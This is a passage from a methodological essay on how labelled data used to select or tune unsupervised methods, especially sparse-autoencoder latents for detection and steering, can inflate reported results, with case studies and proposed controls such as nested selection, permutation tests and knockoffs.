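| Boxes from Selective Search, which needs no training | 22.8 | 45.9 |

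Without boxes, CAM's score on the bird photographs fell by 40 points. Classification accuracy is a poor substitute for boxes when choosing a model, because localisation is best early in training and then declines, while classification keeps improving until near the end. Choosing the best classifier therefore picks a model that has become worse at localisation.

The replacements that worked also relied on human labels, but from other data. The first network learned from boxes people had drawn on other collections of photographs, and CLIP learned from captions. Selective Search, which merges similar neighbouring regions of an image according to fixed rules, was the only source with no learned supervision, and it failed, mostly because of the threshold. When Murtaza and colleagues chose the model with Selective Search but set the threshold with true test boxes, CAM scored 61.2% on the birds.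 Setting the threshold with Selective Search as well lowered the score to 22.8%.

Their results also update the conclusion that no method had improved on CAM. A 2023 method called SAT, tuned with true boxes, scored 90.9% on the birds and 69.5% on ImageNet. The ImageNet score is slightly higher than the 68.7% that Choe and colleagues' best network achieved in 2020 by training on the boxes. But SAT uses a more recent network design, and a box-trained model with the same design might also have improved. SAT depends less on boxes than CAM does, although choosing its model and threshold without boxes still lowered its score on the birds by about 20 points.

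### Disentangled representations and lucky seeds

If computer-generated pictures differ only in the colour, size and position of a single object, a disentangled representation describes each picture with a list of numbers in which one number varies with the colour, another with the size, and so on. Researchers hoped to learn such representations from the pictures alone.

*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* proves that this is impossible without further assumptions. Rotation provides a simple example. Let two factors, $z_1$ and $z_2$, be independent and follow the standard normal distribution, and define

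$$u_1 = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad u_2 = \frac{z_1 - z_2}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

The new factors are also independent and standard normal. If one program draws pictures from $z_1$ and $z_2$, another can start from $u_1$ and $u_2$, undo the rotation, and draw the same pictures with the same frequencies. No number of pictures is therefore enough to tell which pair of factors is the real one, even though changing $u_1$ alone changes both original factors. The theorem shows that infinitely many such mixtures exist for any set of independent factors with a probability density.

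Real data may still have enough structure for a method with suitable assumptions to succeed. The researchers tested this by training more than 12,000 models. They applied six methods to seven datasets, with six strengths of the penalty meant to encourage disentanglement and 50 random seeds for each combination. They used the known factors to compute six disentanglement scores. On average, the choice of method explained 37% of the variation in the scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the remaining 41% was due to the random seed. In many cases, a model with a bad setting outscored one with a good setting because of its seed.

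The researchers found no way to pick good models without labels. Reconstruction error and similar measures had no consistent relationship with disentanglement. They also tried choosing a setting by its score on one dataset and using it on another. The transferred setting did at least as well as a randomly chosen model 59% of the time when the score stayed the same, and 55% of the time when the score changed too. When the dataset and score stayed the same and only the seed changed, it did so 81% of the time. So a published example of a well-disentangled model may show only that such a model exists, and someone needed labels to find it. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020), in *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, extended the study to eight datasets and more than 14,000 models and came to the same conclusions.

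Very few labels are enough to pick out a good model. Locatello, Tschannen and colleagues (2019), in *Disentangling Factors of Variation Using Few Labels*, trained models in groups of 36 (six settings with six seeds each) and chose the best in each group by its disentanglement score on 100 labelled pictures. Scores from the more suitable disentanglement metrics agreed well with scores on 10,000 test pictures. These metrics still worked when a tenth of the labels were random or when the labels gave each factor only roughly, as one of five values. A hundred pictures is between 0.01% and 0.5% of the data, depending on the dataset, but each picture was labelled for every factor, so the number of individual labels was several times larger.

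The case for training on these labels was less clear-cut than in parsing or localisation. A model trained only on the 100 labelled pictures did worse than one trained without labels and then selected with them. But adding the labels to the unsupervised training gave the best result in 70.5% of trials. When the labels covered only two of the factors, using 100 labels for training and using them for selection worked equally well.

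### How far the four cases carry over

| Case | Labels used | Gain from tuning or selecting with them | Result when labels train a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCS | the test answers, to set one sign | decides between 29% and 71% | 83.7%, from up to 600 other labelled questions per dataset |
| Parsing | 15 sentences | 12.5 points (39.0 to 51.5) | 42.1, or 53.4 with extra techniques |
| Parsing | 55 sentences | 12.1 points (39.0 to 51.1) | 55.5, or 61.2 with extra techniques |
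| Parsing | 1,700 sentences | 13.0 points (39.0 to 52.0) | 81.2, or 85.1 with extra techniques |
| Localisation of birds | 1,000 images | 39.8 points (29.4% to 69.2%) | 95.8% |
| Disentanglement | 100 pictures | makes it possible to identify good models | worse alone, but best in 70.5% of trials with unlabelled data added |

The parsing gains are for ON-LSTM, the parser that gained most. The bird row combines CAM's scores from Murtaza and colleagues with a score from Choe and colleagues, who trained the same network design on the same 1,000 images and used the threshold that worked best on the test images.

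The clearest parallel with SAEs is the detection task in AxBench, where using a small number of labels to choose among latents that were already trained also improved results a great deal. Selecting a latent, like tuning a parser, should stop yielding improvements once the best candidate has been found, while a trained probe can keep benefiting from more labels.

Labels alone did poorly in disentanglement and, at first, in parsing, because there was too little labelled data to learn the whole task. By contrast, Kantamneni and colleagues found that when labels were scarce, SAEs had no advantage on average over ordinary probes. This is probably because an ordinary probe also benefits from unlabelled data. It works on the activations of a language model that has already learned from a vast amount of text, and it only has to find one direction in them.

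Farquhar and colleagues' criticism applies to SAEs in a different form. CCS returns a single direction, so a prominent feature such as Alice's opinion can displace the intended one, whereas an SAE's dictionary can represent both. In the banana experiment, the activations still contained the sentiment of the review, and an SAE might well have had one latent for the sentiment and another for the added word. The risk then lies in selecting a latent with the contrast set, because "Banana" could mislead the selection in the same way as "therefore" if it appeared mostly in the positive reviews.

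The impossibility theorem applies less directly to SAEs, because they have a linear decoder and their training rewards sparsity, neither of which the theorem assumes. Suppose each of two independent features is active on a tenth of all tokens. A dictionary with one latent for each feature has an average of 0.2 active latents per token. If it used the rotated versions $u_1$ and $u_2$ instead, both would be active whenever either feature was, for an average of 0.38. The sparsity penalty therefore favours the original features, so the data can be enough to identify them. This works only if the features really are sparse and the penalty is well chosen. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's experiments showed that when L0 is too low, training favours mixtures of features again.

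The two findings about choosing models without labels are more worrying for SAEs. Models chosen by classification accuracy were bad at localisation, and reconstruction error did not identify disentangled models. Reconstruction has been a similarly poor predictor of which SAEs steer well. Random seeds also need attention, although the 41% from the disentanglement study is not an estimate for SAEs, which have a different design and purpose. A researcher who trains several dictionaries with identical settings and reports the one with the best labelled score has used labels to choose a seed.

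All four audits could measure what labels contributed because each task had accepted answers, such as phrases marked by a linguist or a box drawn around an object in an image. Researchers who use an SAE to detect a known concept can make the same measurement. Those who hope to discover concepts that nobody has named have no labels to train a supervised model on, so they cannot run the comparison that showed how much labels contributed in parsing and localisation.

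## Is a comparison with a supervised method still fair?

Suppose the cooking researcher chooses a latent with her 1,000 labelled texts and finds that it detects cooking better than a method that used no labels. She can't tell from this whether the SAE or the labels made the difference. The objection to such comparisons has four steps:

1. The SAE pipeline used labels to choose a latent, a layer or a steering strength.
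2. A supervised method, such as a probe or a trained steering vector, could have used the same labels.
3. Labels usually improve results, so if only one side has them, nobody can separate their effect from that of the method.
4. The fair rival is therefore a supervised method with the same labels, and a win over a label-free method is weak evidence for the SAE.

Wu and colleagues followed this reasoning in AxBench when they chose SAE latents with the same labelled examples that trained the supervised methods. SAE steering lost to prompting, which uses no labels, and that loss is more informative because SAE steering had them.

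The premises don't always hold. Arad and colleagues filtered latents by output score, without labelled examples of the concept. They also chose the steering strength without a judge, by balancing how often the words promoted by the latent appeared against how predictable the text was to a language model. In SHIFT, the human input was judgements about latents, which cannot train an ordinary probe. A fair comparison there would be with a method that needs about as much human effort, as the keyword classifier roughly did.

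### Did the labels only look up a direction?

Training fixes a latent's direction before anyone brings in labels, so the SAE learned the direction and the labels only helped the researcher locate it. But she still needs to know whether she could have got a better detector from the same labels.

If the reply is right, latents should do better than fitted directions when labels are scarce, because choosing from a good shortlist should take fewer labels than fitting a direction from scratch. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this with as few as two training examples and found no gain on average. A defender would need to show such a gain, and show that a random dictionary doesn't produce it.

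There may also be no single latent that matches a concept. *Probing and steering biology across Boltz-1s trunk-diffusion boundary* (2026) examines Boltz-1, a model that predicts protein structure. In identifying the parts of a protein that form a helix, a supervised probe had an F1 of 0.85 and the best single latent had 0.73. For strands, the scores were 0.82 and 0.51. A probe trained on all the latents together recovered about 97% of the first probe's F1 in the same part of the model, so the information was still in the dictionary but spread over many latents.

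For steering, a search by activity can return the wrong latent. In an example from Guo and colleagues, Gemma-2-9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the completion of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Switching off the latent that their statistical test ranked first barely changed this probability. Switching off the latent ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, although the change to the activation was only a quarter as large. They picked this example afterwards as an illustration, but their wider results agree with it. On held-out prompts, switching off sets of latents chosen by gradient had larger effects on average than switching off sets chosen by correlation, rank tests or probe coefficients. Supporting the lookup reply for steering would therefore require interventions on fresh prompts, not just a better score on the contrast set.

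### One dictionary for thousands of concepts

Training an SAE takes a lot of compute, but the same dictionary can serve thousands of concepts, while a supervised method needs new training for each one. On this view, comparing the two on a single concept ignores the main advantage of SAEs.

Sharing a dictionary saves repeated training, but selecting latents still requires a separate contrast set for each concept. Data with many tags per text can supply labels for hundreds of concepts at once, but a researcher could use the same tags to train hundreds of probes. Supervised training data can also be cheap. At the price Wu and colleagues report, 144 examples for each of 16,000 concepts would cost less than $140. They argue that supervised dictionaries scale about as well as SAEs for less money, and that adding a concept doesn't require retraining the rest. Supervised dictionaries do, however,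 require someone to list the concepts first.

A supervised method can also share its training across concepts. In *HyperSteer*, Sun, Baskaran and colleagues (2025) trained a network that takes a description of a concept and produces a steering vector for it. They trained it on about 16,000 descriptions and tested it on 500 others. On Gemma-2-9B, it scored 0.934 on the new descriptions, compared with 1.091 for prompting. On descriptions used in training, the network scored 1.091, prompting 1.075 and the named SAE latents 0.191. As they added concepts, the computation the network needed to reach a given loss fell, whereas for ReFT-r1 it stayed about the same.

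This is a strong answer, but all the descriptions, including the 500 unseen ones, came from SAE latents, so the test did not go far beyond concepts an SAE had supplied. The cost argument would be convincing if someone added up the full cost of both approaches for the same thousand concepts, including labels for selection, and the SAE was cheaper at equal quality.

### Can a researcher inspect a latent but not a probe?

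A probe is also a direction, so a researcher can run it over general text and read the passages where it scores highest. Kantamneni and colleagues did this with an ordinary probe and found the same flaw with full stops that their latent had exposed.

The case for an advantage from SAEs is stronger when the data mixes several cues, as the SHIFT data mixed gender and profession. A probe trained on those biographies combines the two cues in one direction, whereas a person inspecting SAE latents could remove those for one cue and keep those for the other.

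The best evidence for this reply would be an experiment on predicting failures. One group would read passages for a set of latents, another would read as many passages for a probe trained on the same labels, and each would predict where its detector fails on new kinds of text. Existing results are mixed. The description of the "living room" latent was accurate, but readers couldn't have predicted from it that the latent would fail on French. In any case, readability can justify choosing a less accurate latent, but it doesn't make an accuracy comparison fair when the methods had unequal access to labels.

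### The supervised baseline was tuned too

Researchers also use labels to choose settings for supervised methods, but the advantages cancel only if each side gets a similar number of tries on similar data. Wu and colleagues tuned each method separately, but some of their baselines still performed far below what the same kind of method can achieve.

*Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) revisited several of these methods and searched 72 combinations of settings for each method and training objective. It also varied the steering strength during training. The table gives steering scores on Gemma-2-9B for concepts taken from two layers. The preference objective trains the model to favour an answer that includes the concept over one that doesn't.

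| Method | Version | Layer 20 concepts | Layer 31 concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained steering vector | AxBench | 0.024 | 0.008 |
| Trained steering vector | retuned | 0.788 | 0.580 |
| Trained steering vector | retuned, preference objective | 0.892 | 0.624 |
| LoRA | AxBench | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| LoRA | retuned | 0.578 | 0.549 |
| LoRA | retuned, preference objective | 0.631 | 0.633 |
| Prompting | AxBench | 1.075 | 1.072 |

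A method that looked useless in AxBench became one of the best, while LoRA, a lightweight form of finetuning, hardly changed. On the smaller Gemma-2-2B, however, *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) reports 0.914 for a LoRA, compared with about 0.64 in AxBench.

Comparisons between papers need care, though. Arad and colleagues used a different language model as judge and drew new instructions, and even their unfiltered latents scored well above the AxBench figures. Anyone who defends a comparison as fair because the methods were tuned equally should therefore report how many settings they tried for each method and on which examples, and have one judge grade all the results.

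### Selecting concepts instead of latents

Even with equal labels and equal tuning, a comparison can still be unfair if researchers keep only the concepts for which they have found a good latent. This concept selection differs from latent selection, in which researchers fix the concept and look for the latent that fits it best.

Suppose SAE steering scores 0.7 on 100 concepts and 0.1 on another 400, for an average of 0.22. LoRA scores 0.9 on the same 100 and 0.525 on the rest, for an average of 0.6. If the researcher reports the SAE's score on its best 100 concepts and copies LoRA's average over all 500 from an earlier paper, the SAE seems to win by 0.7 to 0.6. But LoRA is ahead on those 100 concepts, by 0.9 to 0.7. Fresh test data would not reveal the mistake, because every number is accurate.

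The comparison by Arad and colleagues has this problem. They dropped concepts whose latents had low output scores, then compared their average on the remaining concepts with AxBench scores for all concepts. At layer 31, their 0.470 exceeded the 0.401 of ReFT-r1, the best method of its type. At layer 20, they reported that their 0.546 was 90.7% of the best such method's score, but that percentage is relative to LoRA's 0.602. Relative to ReFT-r1's 0.630, it is 87%. Scoring the other methods on only the concepts that passed the filter would make the comparison fairer at both layers.

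### A test case from Stack Exchange

Most of these issues occur together in *Steering LLMs? Actually, Sparse Autoencoders can outperform simple baselines*, by Jørgensen and Hansen. They wanted to show that SAEs steer much better than AxBench suggested when labelled data, rather than a language model's descriptions, determine what each latent stands for.

Their labels were the tags on Stack Exchange posts. They scored each of about 131,000 latents against each tag by calibrated F1, where $\tau$ is the cut-off for the share of a post's tokens on which the latent is active:

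$$F_1^c = \max_\tau \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + w\,FP + FN}, \qquad w = \frac{(1-\pi_0)\,\pi}{\pi_0\,(1-\pi)}.$$

Here $\pi$ is the tag's actual frequency and $\pi_0$ is a reference frequency, set to 0.001. The result is the F1 the latent would have if the tag appeared on one post in a thousand, so scores for common and rare tags are comparable.

The weight $w$ also makes high cut-offs score better. If 1,000 of 100,000 posts have the tag, a low cut-off might find 400 of them and wrongly flag 50 others, while a high one might find 300 and wrongly flag 5. The low cut-off has the better ordinary F1 (0.55 against 0.46), but the high one has the better calibrated F1 (0.44 against 0.42). Jørgensen and Hansen think this suits the data because people often mention a topic in passing without tagging it, so a high cut-off picks out posts that are mainly about the topic. Ordinary F1 also worked well in a later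 run, after they had raised the minimum number of posts per tag from 20 to 50, but they don't know why.

Three filters then removed tags with too few posts, removed latents with an output score below 0.001, and kept the 50 best-matching pairs of latent and tag.

They tuned $\pi_0$ and the minimum number of posts by hand, inspecting steered texts and adjusting the values to raise the judge's concept ratings. So the pipeline drew on the judge's ratings as well as users' tags. They tuned only at layer 32 and on seven forums: academia, biology, history, law, literature, physics and sports. They did not use layer 17 or the chemistry, computer science, cooking and politics forums for tuning.

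To steer Gemma-2-9B, they fixed the latent at one of 20 values while the model answered 20 instructions. They chose the value on 15 of the instructions, scored it on the other five, and averaged the scores over many such splits. They present separate strengths for each pair as a departure from AxBench, but Wu and colleagues also chose a strength for each concept, using only five instructions. The new procedure may therefore have found slightly better strengths.

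### Close to LoRA, but on other concepts

On several forums, the selected latents steered about as well as AxBench's LoRA reference, though they remained below prompting. Results were broadly similar across forums, including those held out from tuning, which is good evidence against overfitting to the seven forums. A more lenient protocol probably doesn't explain the gain, because when Jørgensen and Hansen ran 100 random latents with their Neuronpedia descriptions through the same procedure, the scores largely agreed with AxBench's.

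But Jørgensen and Hansen did not train a LoRA on their own concepts. They tested the SAE on the 50 pairs it matched best, while the LoRA score is an average over AxBench's concepts, which nobody had filtered this way. The new concepts also seem easier. Prompting scored clearly higher on them than on the Neuronpedia descriptions, and they suggest that the model understands simple tags such as "baseball" better. Easier concepts might have helped a LoRA too.

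They consider the related objection that the judge simply understands the new labels better. Their answer relies on the concept rating, the only one of the three grades that depends on the label. Latents scored far below prompting on this rating with Neuronpedia descriptions, but most of the gap closed with the new labels. They argue that if clearer labels had only made the judge more generous, both methods should have gained and the gap should have remained.

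This is a reasonable answer about the judge, and it compares both methods on the same concepts and instructions. But it is less conclusive than it looks because the rating stops at 2, so prompting had less room to improve if it was already near the top. The rating also doesn't measure damage to the rest of the answer. In one of the paper's examples, a model steered towards China answered a question about what to see in Montgomery, Alabama, with a guide to Beijing. The answer scored 2 for the concept, 0 for following the instruction and 0 overall. Most importantly, closing the gap with prompting on one rating can't show how a LoRA would have done on these concepts.

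Their ablations help explain the improvement. Less sparse dictionaries steered about as well, and removing the output-score filter made only a modest difference. Another test kept the selected latents but restored their original Neuronpedia descriptions. These latents still steered better than random ones, even without the output-score filter. Better descriptions can't explain that result, so part of the gain came from which latents, and therefore which concepts, were selected.

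The study is good evidence that this dictionary contains some latents that steer well and that people can use human tags to find them. It is weaker support for the claim that SAEs match LoRA in general, partly because the method did not steer Llama-3.1-8B well with another collection of SAEs. Competing methods could have been trained on the same tags, since every tag had enough posts to compute at least a difference-in-means direction. A LoRA could also be trained on the posts, or on answers generated for each tag, as in AxBench. That comparison would show what the SAE adds when both methods have the labels and the favourable concepts.

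### Generating hypotheses and claiming discoveries

Using labels to select latents does no harm if the result is only a candidate for a later test. In *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue that SAEs have done poorly mainly on tasks where the researcher names the concept in advance. They recommend SAEs for questions such as what makes people click on a headline. The answer may be a familiar concept, such as surprise, as long as the researcher did not know beforehand that it was the answer.

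In one study, researchers trained an SAE on representations of headlines, kept the latents that best predicted clicks, and had a language model describe each one. The descriptions became hypotheses, for instance that headlines about protests get more clicks. The clicks are labels, and scrambling them would change which latents are kept. Once they have a hypothesis, though, researchers can label directly which headlines are about protests and test it without the latent. Methods can also be compared here with the same labels. A baseline that used the same clicks to select coordinates of the original representations, instead of latents, produced fewer statistically significant hypotheses.

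The test needs headlines that weren't used to select the latents. If none of 16,384 latents were related to clicks, the best would still have a correlation of about 0.13 with them on 1,000 headlines by chance. Marking the same headlines by hand could preserve much of that chance correlation. On 1,000 new headlines, the correlation would usually be below 0.06. A researcher who tests 20 hypotheses on the new headlines also has to correct for only 20 tests instead of 16,384.

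Other papers describe the step in similar terms. *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (2026) ranks latents by differences in means computed from labels, fits a sparse probe to the top-ranked ones, and calls the result "hypothesis generation". *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) combines generating many hypotheses with methods for testing many at once.

Label-based selection undermines the claim that an SAE discovered a concept without anyone looking for it. A researcher who builds a contrast set for cooking has looked for cooking, and her search will return a best latent whatever the dictionary contains. If that latent clearly beats the best latent from a random dictionary, she can still claim that the SAE's dictionary, trained without cooking labels, has a latent that tracks cooking.

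To claim a discovery, a researcher would have to find the latent before using any labels for its concept. *Probing and steering biology across Boltz-1s trunk-diffusion boundary* cites a possible case. Automatic descriptions of a protein model's latents revealed a pattern in kinases (a family of enzymes) that was missing from the annotations in the protein database SwissProt. A language model's judgements helped to find the pattern, but SwissProt's labels could not have guided the search.

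## How can label use be reported and controlled?

Readers can judge how much labels helped a pipeline only if the paper reports where the pipeline used them. Lao proposes a six-row disclosure checklist for computer vision.

| Item | What authors should state |
|---|---|
| Pre-training dependence | whether the method relies on a model already trained elsewhere, which one, and at what scale |
| Frozen or adapted | whether that model stays fixed or changes, and in which layers |
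| Pre-training data | their size and type, whether they are public, and how far they overlap with the task |
| Data distribution | sources, filtering rules, and biases such as centred objects |
| Invariances | which alterations of an image the model learns to ignore, and where this goes wrong |
| Leakage risks | whether anyone tuned settings or pre-trained representations on the evaluation data |

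Lao keeps the list short so that it is easy to fill in, and compares it to the existing practice of reporting compute. For an SAE study, most of the answers would describe the language model and its training text. Only the last row concerns tuning on evaluation data, and it would not cover labels from a separate set of texts. If the cooking researcher chose her latent on 600 labelled texts and tested it on 200 others, she could correctly answer "no" without mentioning the 600.

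### A record of where labels entered

A fuller record would list every stage at which someone made a choice. The format below is a new proposal. For each stage, it gives the source of the labels, the number of labelled examples, the number of alternatives compared, the data used to make the choice, and whether the reported score comes from the same data. The entries describe the AxBench latent that Wu and colleagues chose using labels.

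| Stage | Source of labels | Labelled examples | Alternatives compared | Data used | Same data as the reported score? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary training | none | none | not applicable | unlabelled text | no |
| Layer and dictionary | none stated | not stated | not stated | not stated | unclear |
| Concepts | language models' descriptions of latents | one description per concept | none (500 sampled per layer) | Neuronpedia's lists | no |
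| Latent | whether the writer had to include the concept | 144 per concept | about 16,000 or 131,000 latents | training texts | no |
| Token pooling | none stated | not stated | not stated | not stated | unclear |
| F1 cut-off | as for the latent | not stated | all possible cut-offs | not stated | possibly |
| Steering strength | GPT-4o mini's grades | 70 answers per concept, three grades each | 14 strengths | five instructions | no, five others |
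| Detection score | as for the latent | about 72 per concept | none | test texts | yes, this is the measurement |

Choosing the latent or strength therefore can't have inflated the detection AUROC or the steering score, but choosing the cut-off may have inflated F1. GPT-4o mini wrote the positive texts for both selection and testing and also graded the steering, so a quirk of that model could affect several rows.

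Such a record takes little effort to keep while a project is running, but it is hard to reconstruct afterwards because few people list the settings they abandoned. Readers can't learn from the record what the researchers forgot or left out.

### What existing standards add

*REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023) is a checklist of 32 questions that 19 researchers from several fields agreed on for research that uses machine learning. Some of the questions, such as how researchers split their data, tuned their settings and selected the model they report, overlap with the label record.

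Three others go further, covering how researchers dealt with duplicate or related examples on both sides of a split, how they justify their baselines, and whether each input is legitimate for the task. Baselines need justifying because a new method looks better against baselines that had less tuning. As an example of an illegitimate input, Kapoor and colleagues describe hospital software that predicted sepsis partly from whether a patient had received antibiotics, which doctors usually prescribe after diagnosing sepsis. The latent that recognised AI-written texts by their full stops had a comparable flaw.

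The checklist is for studies that use a model's performance as evidence for a scientific claim, so it doesn't cover a paper that only proposes a new type of SAE. Kapoor and colleagues think parts of the list could still help with such papers.

Kapoor and Narayanan ask authors to complete model info sheets with precise arguments that no leakage occurred. These arguments give a reviewer more to challenge than a ticked box does.

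Some evidence suggests that checklists change behaviour. Kapoor and colleagues report that about half of the papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, included code and data in 2018, and over 75% did after it introduced a checklist in 2019. Sharing may have been increasing anyway, and it is easier to share code than to admit to searching through thousands of latents.

### Nested selection in seven steps

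Reporting shows where labels entered but doesn't correct the score. Nested selection corrects it by keeping the test data out of every choice. With 1,000 labelled texts, the cooking researcher would proceed as follows.

1. List all the options in advance, including layers, dictionaries, ways of pooling tokens, scoring rules and cut-offs.
2. Group texts that belong together, such as pages from one website, and divide the groups into five parts of about 200 texts.
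3. Set one part aside as test data.
4. Use each of the remaining four parts in turn for validation. For every combination of settings, choose a latent on the other three parts and score it on the validation part.
5. Keep the combination with the best average validation score, and use all four parts to choose its latent and cut-off.
6. Score that latent once on the test part.
7. Repeat steps 3 to 6 with each of the other parts as test data, and report the average and spread of the five scores.

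Moving the ranking of measurements inside the training data in this way lowered the AUROC in the Parkinson's audit from 0.998 to 0.711.

With 300 combinations of settings, step 4 requires 6,000 searches for a latent. She can run each text through the model once and store the latents' values, so she doesn't have to rerun the model for each search. Steering takes much more work because every candidate needs newly generated answers and new grades.

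The five rounds may select different latents, so the average measures how well the procedure works, not how good any one latent is. To get a latent to use, she would run steps 4 and 5 on all five parts. To score that latent, she would have to set aside extra labelled texts that the procedure never uses.

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) separates its data further, using 60% of its text to train SAEs, 20% to assign a concept to each latent, and the last 20% to test the effect of removing that latent. This also keeps the test texts out of SAE training, which a researcher using a downloaded SAE usually can't guarantee.

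Nested selection can't detect a misleading cue that appears in all five parts. If "therefore" marks the reasoning texts everywhere, the latent that responds to that word will be selected in every round and score well each time. The procedure also stops protecting her if she sees a disappointing average, rewrites the contrast set and starts again with the same texts.

### Rerunning the search on shuffled labels

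If she has too few texts to hold any out, she can ask how good a result the same search would find if the labels meant nothing. She shuffles the labels, repeats the entire search, including the choice of layer, latent and cut-off, and records the best score. After $B$ shuffles, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of shuffles that score at least as high as the real labels}}{B + 1}.$$

A permutation test must repeat the whole latent search after each shuffle of the labels. Suppose a researcher searches a dictionary of 16,384 pure-noise latents using 144 texts. The best latent will typically have an AUROC of 0.69. If she keeps that latent fixed and shuffles only the labels, its AUROC will vary around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.048, so a score of 0.69 will look like a four-in-100,000 event. If she repeats the search after each shuffle, the best latent will again score about 0.69,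 and the p-value will usually be unremarkable.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, ran a test of this kind on a small Qwen model. They compared its answers to introspective questions, such as what fascinates it, with its answers to practical requests, such as requests for recipes. Across about 32,000 latents, the largest difference in mean activity between the two groups was 31.55, compared with an average of 1.43 over 200 random regroupings of the answers.

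Their shuffles should have moved all answers to a prompt together, because there were only 40 prompts with 100 answers each, and answers to the same prompt resemble each other. The introspective group also contained only answers with certain words, and the team had chosen those words from the same answers, so a full test would have rebuilt the word list after every shuffle. The gap is so wide that these omissions probably don't change the conclusion, but they could if the gap were narrower.

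Shuffling the labels can also expose a faulty nested procedure. With shuffled labels, the average AUROC on the test parts should be 0.5, and a clearly higher value means that information is leaking. But shuffling text by text misses leaks between related texts, because two pages from one website will no longer share a label. If all the pages on each site have the same label, shuffling the labels by whole website solves this.

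For detection, the shuffles again require mostly arithmetic on stored values. For steering with the AxBench procedure, 200 shuffles would require 14,000 new answers and 42,000 grades per concept. A small p-value shows that some latent differs between the two groups, but it is little evidence of what that latent means. The "therefore" latent would also differ, as would many latents in a random dictionary.

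### Four arms

To find out where a score comes from, a researcher can run four methods on the same concepts, texts and splits:

- a trained dictionary, with the latent chosen without labels
- a trained dictionary, with the latent chosen with labels
- a random dictionary of the same width and sparsity, with the latent chosen with labels
- a probe trained on the same labels.

Three differences between their scores are informative.

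| Difference | What it measures | Closest existing result |
|---|---|---|
| Trained dictionary with labels, minus trained dictionary without | what labels add to the choice of latent | 0.917 − 0.695 = 0.222 AUROC (Wu and colleagues) |
| Trained dictionary with labels, minus random dictionary with labels | what training the dictionary adds | 0.72 − 0.64 = 0.08 accuracy (Korznikov and colleagues, frozen encoder) |
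| Probe, minus trained dictionary with labels | what the freedom to use any direction adds | 0.942 − 0.917 = 0.025 AUROC (Wu and colleagues, difference-in-means) |

AxBench includes every arm except a random dictionary. Korznikov and colleagues test one, but on other tasks and with another measure, so the three numbers can't be combined into a single comparison. Adding a random dictionary to AxBench would complete the comparison.

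Random directions can score far below a trained SAE. *TRAIL-UKB*, the study of health records, matched latents to simple rules about patients and scored the agreement with a correlation that is 1 when the match is perfect. The median was 0.699 for the trained SAE and 0.220 for random directions. But thresholded coordinates of the original activation had a median of 0.751, so beating random directions doesn't prove that training an SAE was necessary. Researchers should choose the type of control before seeing any scores.

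A researcher comparing two designs also needs enough training runs. *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares two designs with 13 random seeds each, using a permutation test that shuffles runs between the designs. With only three runs per design, there are 20 ways to divide the six runs, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 0.1, however large the difference. With 13 runs per design, there are over ten million ways. The study also registered its metrics and main comparisons in advance, chose one setting on separate pilot runs, and marked later comparisons as exploratory.

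Training takes the most compute. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one A100 graphics processor to train each dictionary, so 13 runs in each of two arms would take 312 hours. A fully random dictionary like Chanin's needs no training, but it is a weaker control.

Results obtained with and without labels also need to be presented separately. Shi and colleagues recommended two protocols for parsers and advised comparing methods only within a protocol. In the first, researchers tune without any labels. In the second, they use as few labelled sentences as possible and compare the result with a supervised parser trained on the same sentences. For SAEs, this means that a latent chosen without labels should be compared with other label-free methods, and a latent chosen with labels should be compared with the probe.

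The four arms can't show whether a latent does what its label suggests inside the model. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* linked latents in small Pythia language models to the next word that was unusually common when the latent was active. Its criterion rejected all 16 artificial latents tested, including random directions. But removing the real latents that passed affected predictions of the linked word more than other predictions in only 45% of cases. The share was 0.5% for comparison latents with similar activity, so the criterion was informative but often wrong about function.

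### Knockoffs

A researcher may want to list every latent related to a label, not just the best one. If she tests 16,384 latents at the usual 5% level and none is related to the label, about 800 will still pass by chance. She can limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of listed latents that are unrelated to the label.

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, does this with a method called Model-X knockoffs. It creates an artificial copy of each latent, called a knockoff, without looking at the labels. The knockoffs should be so similar to the originals that swapping any latent with its knockoff leaves the overall pattern of values statistically unchanged. A classifier is then fitted to the originals and knockoffs together. If $\beta_j$ is its weight for latent $j$ and $\tilde\beta_j$ its weight for the knockoff, the latent's lead is

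$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde\beta_j|.$$

A latent that tells the classifier nothing new about the label is as likely to lose to its knockoff as to beat it. The number of latents that lose by at least $t$, written $L(t)$, is therefore an estimate of how many win by that much through luck. If $N(t)$ latents win by at least $t$ in all, the method keeps them at the smallest $t$ for which

$$\frac{1 + L(t)}{N(t)} \le q,$$

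where $q$ is the chosen limit on the false discovery rate.

Enkhbayar applied this to a 32,768-latent SAE for Pythia-70M and 4,096 film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. The method needs more sentences than latents, so Enkhbayar first kept the 512 latents with the highest average activity, a step that uses no labels. With $q = 0.1$, the method kept 129 of the 512. For a list of 129, the rule allows at most 11 latents to lose by the same margin.

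The guarantee depends on the knockoffs imitating the latents well, which is doubtful here. Enkhbayar drew them from a normal distribution with the same averages and correlations as the latents. SAE latents are never negative and often exactly zero, which a normal distribution cannot reproduce. One of the ten strongest latents was active on only 5% of the inputs. The correlations were also estimates from the same sentences. Enkhbayar acknowledges the normal approximation in the abstract but elsewhere describes the guarantee as holding for any distribution.

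Even if the guarantee were valid, it would not support everything the paper concludes. It would limit the average share of false discoveries over many repetitions, not the share in this particular list. The paper also says that about 75% of the examined latents carry no signal about sentiment, but a latent can carry signal and still fail the test. The test measures whether a latent adds information beyond the other 511, so two latents that both track praise could each fail because the other makes it redundant.

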